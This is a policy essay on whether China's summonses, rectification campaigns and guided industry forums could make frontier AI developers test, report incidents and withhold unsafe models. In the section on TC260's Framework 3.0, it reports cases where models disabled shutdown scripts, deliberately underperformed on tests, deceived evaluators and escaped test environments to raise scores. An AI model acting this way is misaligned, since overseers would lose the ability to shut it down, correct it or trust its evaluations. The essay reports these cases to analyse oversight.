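# Can China's Informal Regulation Deliver Frontier AI Safety? Summonses, Campaigns and Guided Industry Forums

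## What frontier safety would require of Chinese AI developers

Informal regulation is a large part of how China governs its technology companies. Officials tell a company what is wrong and expect it to fix the problem, instead of issuing a ruling or a fine. They rely mainly on three tools. In a summons (yuetan, 约谈), a regulator calls in a company's executives to state problems and demand changes, usually without a formal penalty decision. In a rectification campaign, such as the Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, the central authorities announce a time-limited enforcement drive against a list of problems. In a guided industry forum, the state convenes or steers a meeting where firms receive guidance and often make public pledges. After a summons or an inspection, the firm must carry out corrective work (rectification, 整改) and usually report on it.

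China has no comprehensive AI law, so these tools also matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Could officials use them to make the leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents and hold back unsafe models, or would that take binding law? The question is practical because Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would match Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, before the end of the year. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the model's potential for cyberattacks pushed the White House into what amounts to an approval regime for frontier models.

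### The bodies involved

No single Chinese agency answers for frontier AI. Seven bodies matter most.

| Body | What it controls | Where it meets frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The internet; lead regulator of public AI services | Runs the registration that public AI services must complete before launch |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition, pricing and consumer law | How AI companies compete and treat customers |
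| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecoms and the technology industries | Industrial policy, technical standards and testing |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade, including export controls | Whether advanced models may go abroad |
| Ministry of Public Security | The police, including cybersecurity police | Inspections of registered AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Government plans for AI, including legislation |
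| National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) | National cybersecurity standards | Standards and safety guidance, with no power to punish |

Nobody on this list is mainly responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. The agencies with the most power over companies gained that power for other purposes, such as controlling online content or policing competition.

### The obligations, and what a regulator has to see

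A frontier safety policy is a developer's written commitment to take stated safety measures when a model reaches stated dangerous capabilities. Many leading AI companies outside China have one. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want Chinese regulators to make such policies mandatory. They compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, whereas fire escapes only limit the harm. The policies are meant to prevent disasters that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Such a policy has five main obligations, and a regulator needs a different kind of evidence to enforce each one.

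Developers would first need to test, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, mount a serious cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. A regulator who receives only a summary of the results can confirm little more than that the developer reported a test. The regulator's own experts need access to the model to judge whether the results are right. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), a set of field reports from Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, points out that serious evaluators need saved copies of the model, data on its internal activity and knowledge of its architecture. A public chat window provides none of these. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains large models itself, has much of the necessary skill, but the same reports found little public evidence that it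 has legal authority to demand a company's model before release.

A test result means little until someone has decided what counts as too dangerous. A threshold does this by fixing in advance the level of capability at which the developer must act. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed a Chinese version in July 2025. In their framework, a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk that can halt further development or release. One red line for biology is a model that makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by having developers define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when they will reach it. A regulator has to see the thresholds before the test results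 come in, so that a developer cannot change them to fit the model.

The third obligation is to attach safeguards to each threshold, such as refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring of use, or tighter security around the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). A regulator needs to try to break these safeguards and check how they perform in use, because a written description shows only that the developer knows what the safeguards should be. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make this harder. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, release open-weight models.

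Incident reporting depends on what happens, often inside the company, after something goes wrong. Other jurisdictions have set reporting deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's law allows 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The evidence is in the developer's own logs, so a regulator that relies on reports alone will learn only of the incidents the company chooses to report. To find the others, the regulator needs employees who can speak up safely or access to the logs.

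Finally, someone must be able to stop a release. The regulator has to know about a launch in advance, have the test results, and be able to refuse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Much of China's frontier AI is released as downloadable weights, so the regulator's only effective decision comes before release.

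### What binds developers now

The main legal requirement is filing (备案), the registration and security assessment that public generative AI services must complete before launch. Its basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies the filing requirement to providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise society. Article 4 requires their models to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect commercial fairness and individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. In April 2025 the standards authorities turned these aims into test criteria in a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, which Zhang and colleagues group under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service.

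China therefore already has a pre-launch check with numerical pass marks, which many countries lack. But Zhang and colleagues, who see the standard as a useful precedent, concede that current Chinese measures mainly address content and ordinary security harms. A developer could pass the check without finding out whether its model would help a novice culture a pathogen. The measures also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that uses a powerful model internally, for instance to speed up its own research, does not have to file anything.

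Other binding rules are more general. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. Existing regulations require companies to report incidents. In September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. These guidelines offer advice on running services, so they don't fit well when a model misbehaves in a laboratory months before launch.

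On 6 December 2026 the public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau published results from a year of inspections of registered AI services. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that over 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had failed to carry out the legally required cybersecurity protection scheme. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the bureau named no companies and did not say how many it inspected. The police can evidently get inside AI companies and find faults after filing, but the reported faults concern data and network security, not dangerous capabilities.

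The emphasis is similar in MIIT's field. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models. The project addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements).

### What developers have promised

China's closest equivalent to frontier safety obligations is a set of voluntary commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess safety before making a model public, to keep testing it throughout its life with methods such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. In July 2025 companies signed an updated version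 in Shanghai, at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies with government backing. The update adds a pledge to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields".

Five companies joined in the second round that had not signed the first. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not sign it. But whether a company signed is weak evidence of how much it tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results.

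Of the five obligations, the commitments cover only testing and, loosely, safeguards. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote set no capability threshold and no deadline for reporting incidents to a regulator, and they do not require a company to withhold a model that fails. Enforcement is also weak. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a comparable international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit, had fulfilled it.

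### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

Official guidance has moved faster than the promises. TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency.

The drafters write in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One of their five governing principles is to prevent loss of control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. They also list ways in which a model may depart from what its developer expects, including taking system permissions and outside resources without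 authorisation, deceiving its evaluators, and hiding what it can do.

A boxed passage describes reported cases in which some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after being ordered to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of the test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluation. If a model can distort its own test, an honest developer may submit a false result, and a regulator would need access to the model to detect the error.

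Wen Yuheng, a professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is "not mandatory" but that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products. An official who summons a developer could therefore cite the framework to support informal pressure. But its stated first priority is to promote AI innovation and development, so a developer could also cite it to resist that pressure.

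Officials admit that their means of checking are incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's site, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says that routine professional testing still has gaps, including in tests of whether safety guardrails work. Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing the previous version of the framework, argued that good evaluation will be critical if China wants to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation. Informal tools depend on good evaluation even more than law does, because officials cannot make precise demands without a reliable test.

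Observers disagree about how far this language has reached regulators' daily work. President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to a translation quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI catastrophe. The contributors to Graylin and colleagues drew different lessons from the event. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and saw official thinking begin to move beyond social stability. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still concentrated on information security and content, and that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance duty. The filing criteria support Graylin's reading for now, because the test that a developer must pass has not changed with the leadership's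 language.

### Legislation

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), on the Phoenix news site, also reports that developers and operators are to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Transition periods, guidance and sandboxes (supervised settings where companies can experiment) would ease their burden.

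Disclosure of incidents would be a step towards the obligations above. But in the reported remarks Wang set no date for a bill and did not mention capability thresholds or a power to block a release. Until a draft bill appears, officials can use only the filing system, general cybersecurity law and informal pressure on a frontier developer.

### What developers disclose

The best available count of published safety testing comes from the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) repeats the figures from an October 2026 Reuters report.

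| Published safety information | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Test result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. Another 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could tie to a model.

These percentages probably overstate the gap at the frontier. Nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and most of those cannot have been the most capable models of their day. The companies may also have tested in private, as SemiAnalysis allows, and the assessments they submit for filing go to the regulator, not the public. Even so, only nine new models in more than five years had a public safety result by launch day, and such a result need not concern dangerous capabilities.

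### Five tests for informal pressure

Informal pressure has to pass five tests before anyone could rely on it for frontier safety. One is whether companies respond fast enough. People can copy an open-weight model around the world within hours of release, so a company has to act on a regulator's demand before launch or almost immediately after. An equally important test is whether regulators target the right risks. A company's quick response to a demand about rumours or pricing is evidence that regulators have leverage, but it doesn't show whether they would use it on biological or cyber risk.

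Durability means that the change outlasts the regulator's attention and extends to work the regulator cannot easily inspect. The danger is paper compliance, in which a company produces the documents or gestures officials want without changing its practice. Openness means that outsiders can learn what a regulator demanded and what the company did about it, and that the company can contest a mistaken demand. Even-handedness means that regulators treat the same risk the same way, whoever built the model. DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as partly state-owned and as a national champion, would be an obvious place to look for unequal treatment.

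## How a summons, a campaign and a guided forum work

The three tools are less improvised than the word "informal" suggests. At least four national laws let officials summon a company, the CAC has had a written procedure for doing so since 2015, and the Qinglang campaigns follow a yearly routine. The guided forum has the weakest legal basis of the three.

### The summons

A short regulation sets out how the CAC summons companies that provide internet news. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015), a legal database entry, says the regulation has ten articles, took effect on 1 June 2015 and is still valid. ("Interview" is the usual legal translation of yuetan.) Su (2015), in *Errant portals will face warning*, reports that the CAC had already summoned the leaders of two large portals, NetEase and Sina, in February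 and April of that year, before the regulation took effect. Chen Xinxin, a legal scholar, told Su that regulators of tourism, the environment and public security already had the same system.

A summons starts when officials find a problem. The 2015 rules list nine kinds by Su's count, including using the power to publish or delete news for improper profit. Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* (2015), a summary of a Xinhua report, counts ten, among them slow handling of public complaints and of illegal content. Officials can learn of these problems from their own inspections or from the public, who sent the CAC's reporting centre 25,712 complaints in March 2015. An AI company can be summoned just for missing paperwork. In March 2026 the internet regulator in the city of Wuxi summoned a company that had not registered its generative AI application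 or carried out the required safety evaluation, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

A company cannot decline a summons. It sends its head or editor-in-chief, and at least two law enforcement officers attend and keep a record. The officers point out the problems, give a warning and order corrections. Chen Xinxin saw the meeting as a two-way conversation in which companies learn the reasons for a rule and can explain why it is hard to follow. Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China’s New Internet Rules Raise Questions Over Role of Agency* (2015), a repost of a Radio Free Asia report, likens it to "drinking tea", the state security police's traditional way of warning and intimidating activists. The two accounts are compatible, since the meeting can both inform and frighten an executive.

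After the meeting the company must make the corrections promptly, a word that leaves the deadline to the officials in the room. A company that falls short faces penalties such as warnings, fines or the loss of its licence, according to a law firm's advisory, *China's Cybersecurity Regulators Issue Procedural Rules to Strengthen Enforcement Power* (Cai, 2017). The record of the meeting goes into the company's annual inspection file, so even a company that fixes everything has a summons on its record. Fan Li, a CAC official, said in 2015 that portals would receive heavier punishment if they had not corrected their problems after several summonses, so a company could evidently expect more than one chance.

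The 2015 rules cover news services, so most AI developers fall under broader laws. For the Cybersecurity Law as amended in 2025, the table below uses a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It uses DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* for the Data Security Law and Prighter's *Article 64* for the Personal Information Protection Law.

| Clause | When officials may summon | Whom they may summon | What follows |
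|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A network poses relatively significant security risks, or a security incident has occurred | The legal representative or principal person in charge | The company must take the required measures, rectify and remove hidden dangers |
| Data Security Law, Article 44 | Data handling carries relatively major risks | Relevant organisations and individuals | Officials may require corrections or measures that remove the risk |
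| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 64 | Handling of personal information carries significant risks, or a security incident has occurred | The legal representative or person chiefly in charge | The company must rectify; officials may order an outside compliance audit instead of a summons |

All three clauses leave the judgement of risk to officials. None specifies how many days a company has to make corrections or requires officials to check the result. The privacy law comes closest to requiring a check, because it lets officials make the company hire professional auditors. Article 58, the clause that best fits an AI developer, does not give officials that option.

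Article 58 also suits some frontier risks better than others. It applies to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, which includes every AI company. But the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and protecting them and their data from attack, intrusion and misuse. The theft of a model's weights would clearly fit this definition. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be hard to fit under it, although a company would gain little by disputing this with the regulator that had summoned it.

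A summons appeals to officials mainly because it avoids a slow formal process. DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), a translation of the CAC's draft enforcement rules, sets out that process. Officials normally have seven working days to seek approval to open a case. They then gather evidence, tell the company the proposed penalty and consider its defence. They must decide within 90 days of opening the case, or 150 with the ordinary extension. The company can demand a hearing before a large fine, and can appeal or sue afterwards. According to WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023), the final rules took effect in June 2023 and keep the same sequence from opening a case to carrying out the penalty.

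The draft covers the summons in one sentence, which says that officials may hold a summons before deciding on a penalty and should write up a transcript. It does not say what a company can do if it objects, and Cai noted that the 2015 rules did not either.

### The campaign

A campaign puts similar pressure on a whole industry at once. According to Liu (2023), a reporter for China's Legal Daily, the 2023 Qinglang round began when Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the CAC, named nine priorities for the year. They included paid commenters who manipulate online discussion, harmful trends in short videos, and what children would see online during the summer holidays.

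The CAC then opens individual campaigns with separate notices. The first one after the 2023 Spring Festival dealt with "self-media", the independent accounts that publish news and comment on social platforms. It targeted rumours, malicious hype, impersonation and improper ways of making money.

Provincial and city offices run the campaign in their own areas, but the platforms do most of the searching. They inspect their own services, remove posts and accounts, tighten their rules and report back. The Cybersecurity Law gives officials a firm basis for demanding this. Article 49 requires companies to stop prohibited content when they find it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Article 51 requires them to run complaint channels, which the public uses to send tip-offs.

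When a campaign ends, the authorities publish totals. Niu reported that the 2022 campaigns had removed more than 54.3 million items of illegal or harmful information and acted against 6.8 million accounts. Officials had also taken down over 2,890 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and closed 260,000 groups and forums and more than 7,300 websites. The authorities publish similar figures for AI. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) records the removal of over 98,000 social media accounts that had posted AI-generated material without proper labels.

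Totals like these measure effort, but not how much the platforms missed, how many banned users came back under new names or how many removals were mistakes. They are also far less useful for frontier safety than for content. A count gives at least a rough idea of activity when a platform hosts millions of posts, but China has so few frontier developers that a count of those that had tested their models would mean little.

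Campaigns are temporary by design, and officials know that problems can return once they end. Niu wanted the self-media campaign to produce immediate results and then lead to a system of routine management that would prevent this.

### The guided forum

What companies receive at a guided forum is administrative guidance, official advice that does not directly create legal duties.

On 23 March 2026, for example, Beijing's regulators for markets, commerce, and culture and tourism called in 12 platform companies, including JD.com, Meituan and Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok). ChinaTravelNews' *Beijing summons 12 platforms over unfair competition, abusive rules, and false advertising* (2026) reports that the officials held talks with the companies, gave them guidance and told them what to correct. The officials also published the first batch of problems from a wider campaign against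 "involution-style" competition, meaning price wars and other rivalry that leaves everyone worse off. The meeting was therefore a group summons, a step in a campaign and a guided forum all at once. Officials mix these tools freely, and the differences between them matter less in practice.

The published problems fell into four groups: interference with merchants' decisions, unfair platform rules, false advertising and weak compliance systems. Some platforms had changed merchants' settings without consent to enrol them in promotions. Others had compliance structures that existed in name only. That last finding is encouraging for using these tools on AI safety, because it means officials can recognise paper compliance when they look for it. Each company learned from the list what officials disliked, but the public could not tell which company had done what, because the list referred only to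 "some platforms".

Regulators have also summoned companies that develop AI, though over commercial matters. On 13 February 2026 SAMR summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba and Tencent, and told them to obey competition law in their promotions. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests the meeting may have concerned the "red envelope" giveaways companies launched before the Chinese New Year to promote their AI products.

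When a forum produces pledges, a state-backed industry body often manages them, as the AI Industry Alliance did for the AI safety commitments of December 2024. Under Article 10 of the Data Security Law, the role of such bodies in data security is to write codes of conduct and group standards (technical standards that an association issues itself), encourage self-discipline and guide their members. The article gives them no power to punish.

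They are still useful to a regulator. An industry body can bring in engineers to work out technical details that officials may lack the expertise to write. It can also turn a private request into a public promise, which officials can quote back to the company at a later summons.

### Why companies obey

A company usually obeys because refusing would cost more. Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that neglects certain basic security duties risks a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

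For platforms that fail to stop prohibited content, or that ignore an official order to remove it, Article 69 provides a steeper ladder.

| Stage | What the company faces | Fine for responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Summons (Article 58) | A demand for corrections | None |
| Breach | An order to rectify, a warning and a circulated notice of criticism; possibly a fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | None stated |
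| Refusal to rectify, or serious circumstances | A fine of 500,000–2 million yuan; possibly suspension of business, closure of the website or app, or loss of permits or the operating licence | 50,000–200,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | A fine of 2–10 million yuan, with suspension, closure or loss of permits or the operating licence | 200,000–1 million yuan |

Under Article 70, violations also go into the company's credit record, and the authorities disclose them publicly.

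Ten million yuan is trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, but the closure of an app or a personal fine for the executive who has to attend the meeting is not. In a separate food-safety case in April 2026, SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan and their legal representatives another 19.7 million, according to CMS.

The CAC's 2022 draft gives companies a reason to cooperate. Officials would impose no penalty for a minor breach if the company corrected it promptly and it did no harm. Even a company that disagrees with the regulator may find it easier to make the change than to prove the regulator wrong.

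Companies must also think about what they will need from officials later. The CAC office that summons an AI developer belongs to the same system that handles the filing for the developer's next public service. Trouble with regulators can also disrupt a share listing. In November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, one day after regulators summoned Ant's executives.

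Ignoring a summons carries no specific fine, because none of the penalty clauses in the Cybersecurity Law refers to Article 58. The law's fines punish breaches of other duties, and China has no binding duty to test models for dangerous capabilities. If a developer refused a request for such tests, officials would have to rely on their general influence or find a different breach to punish. They might well find one, as the police did when they inspected AI companies' training data. But a company punished for its data would have no clear legal reason to start testing for biological risks.

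### "Three Letters and One Notice"

SAMR has turned its own ladder into a fixed sequence for competition cases. Kitson Ng explains the system in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The revised Anti-Monopoly Law of 2022 authorised summonses, and a year later SAMR and the State Council's competition committee set up "Three Letters and One Notice". It has four steps:

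1. A Reminder and Urging Letter gives a company an early warning.
2. An Interview Notice summons a company that has not corrected the problem, or whose suspected conduct has already caused public concern. The company must submit written corrective measures within a set period.
3. An Investigation Notice opens a formal case when the evidence justifies it.
4. An Administrative Penalty Decision imposes the punishment. Government bodies receive a recommendation letter instead.

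Provincial authorities generally handle the letter and the summons, and SAMR handles the investigation and the penalty. Officials may open a formal investigation if the company does nothing, corrects only part of the problem or repeats the violation. This process is more orderly than anything in the CAC's 2015 rules, because the company knows what comes next and has to put its plan in writing. But officials still decide whether to escalate.

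The travel platform Ctrip showed how a company can take advantage of that discretion. In August 2025 the market regulator in Guizhou province summoned Ctrip and four other travel platforms over practices that included forcing merchants into exclusive deals and interfering with their prices. It told the platforms to review their own conduct and correct it. In September the city regulator in Zhengzhou summoned Ctrip separately and issued a formal rectification order. Ctrip made no substantive progress. According to a trade association of homestay owners, the company denied any monopolistic conduct and blamed "cognitive discrepancies".

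SAMR opened its own investigation in January 2026 and found the same practices. In July it fined Ctrip 3.52 billion yuan and ordered it to give up 1.66 billion yuan in illegal gains, for a total penalty of 5.18 billion yuan (about $720 million).

Both local summonses took place outside the "Three Letters and One Notice" system, so the case is not a clean test of it. Ng still concludes that companies generally use talks to stall when they think the talks have no real consequences. He recommends clearer triggers for escalation, published deadlines for corrections, independent audits, and an immediate investigation when a company repeatedly or seriously fails to comply.

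His argument is persuasive, and it suggests that the summoning authority's rank matters a lot. A city office that summons a small AI start-up, as Wuxi's did, has a good chance of being taken seriously. The same office might have little effect on a national champion unless Beijing visibly backed it.

### The ByteDance labelling case

The CAC's action against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on 28 April 2026 shows how much of this procedure reaches the public. It concerned rules on labelling AI-generated content that had applied since 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that these rules, a set of measures and a mandatory national standard, require both explicit and implicit labels. Explicit labels are text, sound or graphics that users can plainly notice, while implicit labels are in the file's data, where most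 users will not see them.

Inspectors found faults in three products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut); Maoxiang (Catbox), where users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng (Dreamina), which generates images and video (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC directed local offices to summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). Those offices also ordered rectification, issued warnings and took action against the staff responsible. In its public statement, the CAC told every other platform to follow the labelling rules.

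ByteDance received a warning, the lowest formal sanction, together with the summons. Cai lists warnings among the administrative penalties, so the case had already gone beyond an informal talk.

The CAC named the products and the rules they had broken. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists these rules as the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures on generative AI and the provisions on labelling. The statement also gave the types of action taken, but *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Chen and Cash, 2026) notes that it gave no details. English accounts differ on what happened to the staff. Jiang writes of "strict penalties", while TechNode has "stricter accountability", which could mean anything from a personal fine to a reprimand from their employer.

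The reports of the statement show that ByteDance broke the rules, but not how many items were unlabelled, how long the violations lasted, or whether the visible labels, the hidden ones or both were missing. They also do not mention a deadline for the corrections or a follow-up inspection.

Outsiders can partly make up for this when the issue is labeling, because anyone can generate an image in Jimeng and look for the visible mark. If the CAC had summoned ByteDance over biological tests on an unreleased model, a statement this brief would have left the public no way to find out whether the company had done them.

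## The case that informal pressure could deliver frontier safety

On the optimistic view, informal pressure could get the regulator the tests it asks for, even though outsiders may never learn what a summoned developer did. A handful of companies build China's most capable models, and all of them need the state's goodwill. Officials can demand a change within days, whereas a law takes years, and they can revise the demand as the technology changes.

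No author appears to defend this view in full. Its parts come from Chinese theorists of "agile governance", analysts of China's AI registry and academics who favour the summons. Several of them also want more binding rules.

### A few companies that need the state

China has many AI models but far fewer serious developers. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports a speech by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Xue counted more than 130 large language models in China and said that many were products of "encapsulation", meaning a company had wrapped its own product around an existing model. In a July 2026 interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that large models take so much talent and computing power that perhaps only China and the United States can develop them. He also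 said that China has "a large number" of frontier developers, but there are still few enough that a regulator could gather their leaders in one room.

With so few companies, officials can follow each one closely and compare their answers. They can also make the same demand of every company at once. That weakens a developer's best excuse for skipping a test, which is that a rival will release first.

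The state can influence AI companies with money as well as threats. Cheng (2025) studied how the Chinese state invests in AI companies, regulates them and buys their products, and found that local governments rely on financial support to align companies with Beijing's objectives. A developer that cooperates on safety might therefore hope for a reward. Cheng also found, however, that companies often have reasons to use data from outside government, which limits their dependence on the state. A city that has put money into a developer may also be reluctant to see the developer's next model delayed.

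Two Peking University legal scholars, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, call this relationship "companion-type regulation" (伴侣型监管). They compare it to a marriage in which the partners support and closely watch each other, though they stress that the state and the company are not equals. They put Britain in the same category but describe the state there as less intrusive. By their account, Chinese regulators can demand a company's source code or audit its algorithms, and some rules expressly allow on-site inspections. A developer used to such inspections would find it awkward to refuse access to a model. Ling and Ma therefore support the premise that regulators have leverage, but they decline to judge which national approach is best and do not endorse the conclusion that informal pressure could deliver frontier safety.

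### Agile governance

The Chinese theory closest to this view is agile governance (敏捷治理), which holds that regulators should act early with imperfect rules and keep correcting them. The phrase has official standing. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that the national expert committee listed it among eight principles for AI in June 2019. Zhang and colleagues quote a State Council white paper on national security that applies it to technologies such as AI.

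Xue is one of the theory's architects. In Kaiser Kuo's *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he says regulators usually write a regulation by reviewing all the evidence, consulting experts and the affected parties, and trying to leave no gaps. By the time they finish, AI has changed, so he wants them to move fast instead of trying to be comprehensive. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies. Kuo's outline of the conversation adds a third element, light-touch tools.

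The cooperative part matters for frontier safety because the developer holds most of the information. A company that expects punishment for a worrying test result has a reason not to run the test. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice deals with the same problem formally, by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The table gives dates for estimating how much time informal pressure would save. Those for the three main AI regulations come from Sheehan, except the final date for generative AI, which comes from Ling and Ma. The date for the national law comes from *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI.

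| Binding rule | Draft | Final version | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 4 months |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 months |
| National AI law | No official draft; government announced plans in June 2023 | None | More than 3 years since the announcement |

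The national law and the deep synthesis regulation both support the argument from speed. Officials finished the regulation five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, after years of worry about deepfakes. But the table also shows that Chinese agencies can turn a draft into a binding regulation in three or four months, which weakens the contrast between a quick summons and a slow law. A summons has a clear advantage only when a few months are too long, for example when a developer plans to release a dangerous model next week.

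A better argument is that informal pressure is flexible. The 2023 draft regulation on generative AI required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought chatbots might never achieve, and the final version was much less restrictive. Officials would probably make similar mistakes in their first demands for biological or cyber tests, but they could correct an informal request as soon as a developer's engineers explained the problem.

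Agile governance is broader than informal regulation, however. Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024), in *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that bureaucracies are naturally bad at dealing with uncertainty. They propose sorting AI by type of risk and giving regulators a set of policy tools for each type. A summons might suit one type and a mandatory rule another. In China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister at MIIT, also backs agile governance but wants mandatory standards and continuous monitoring for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars and medical AI. If medical AI should face mandatory standards, then surely a model that could help make a pathogen should too.

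Supporters also disagree about whether agile regulators should act before harm occurs. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, praises China's "small, fast and targeted" approach because it responds to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". That would be a poor principle for biological weapons, where the first observable harm could be a catastrophe. Xue, by contrast, told People's Daily that loss of control was the most concerning AI risk, that it and malicious use had already begun to emerge, and that advance preparation was essential. The case for informal pressure depends on regulators preparing in advance, as Xue recommends. Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, told a Beijing forum in March 2026 that humans must prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape their control, and that this would take agile governance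 and international cooperation, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary (2026).

### The summons as cooperation

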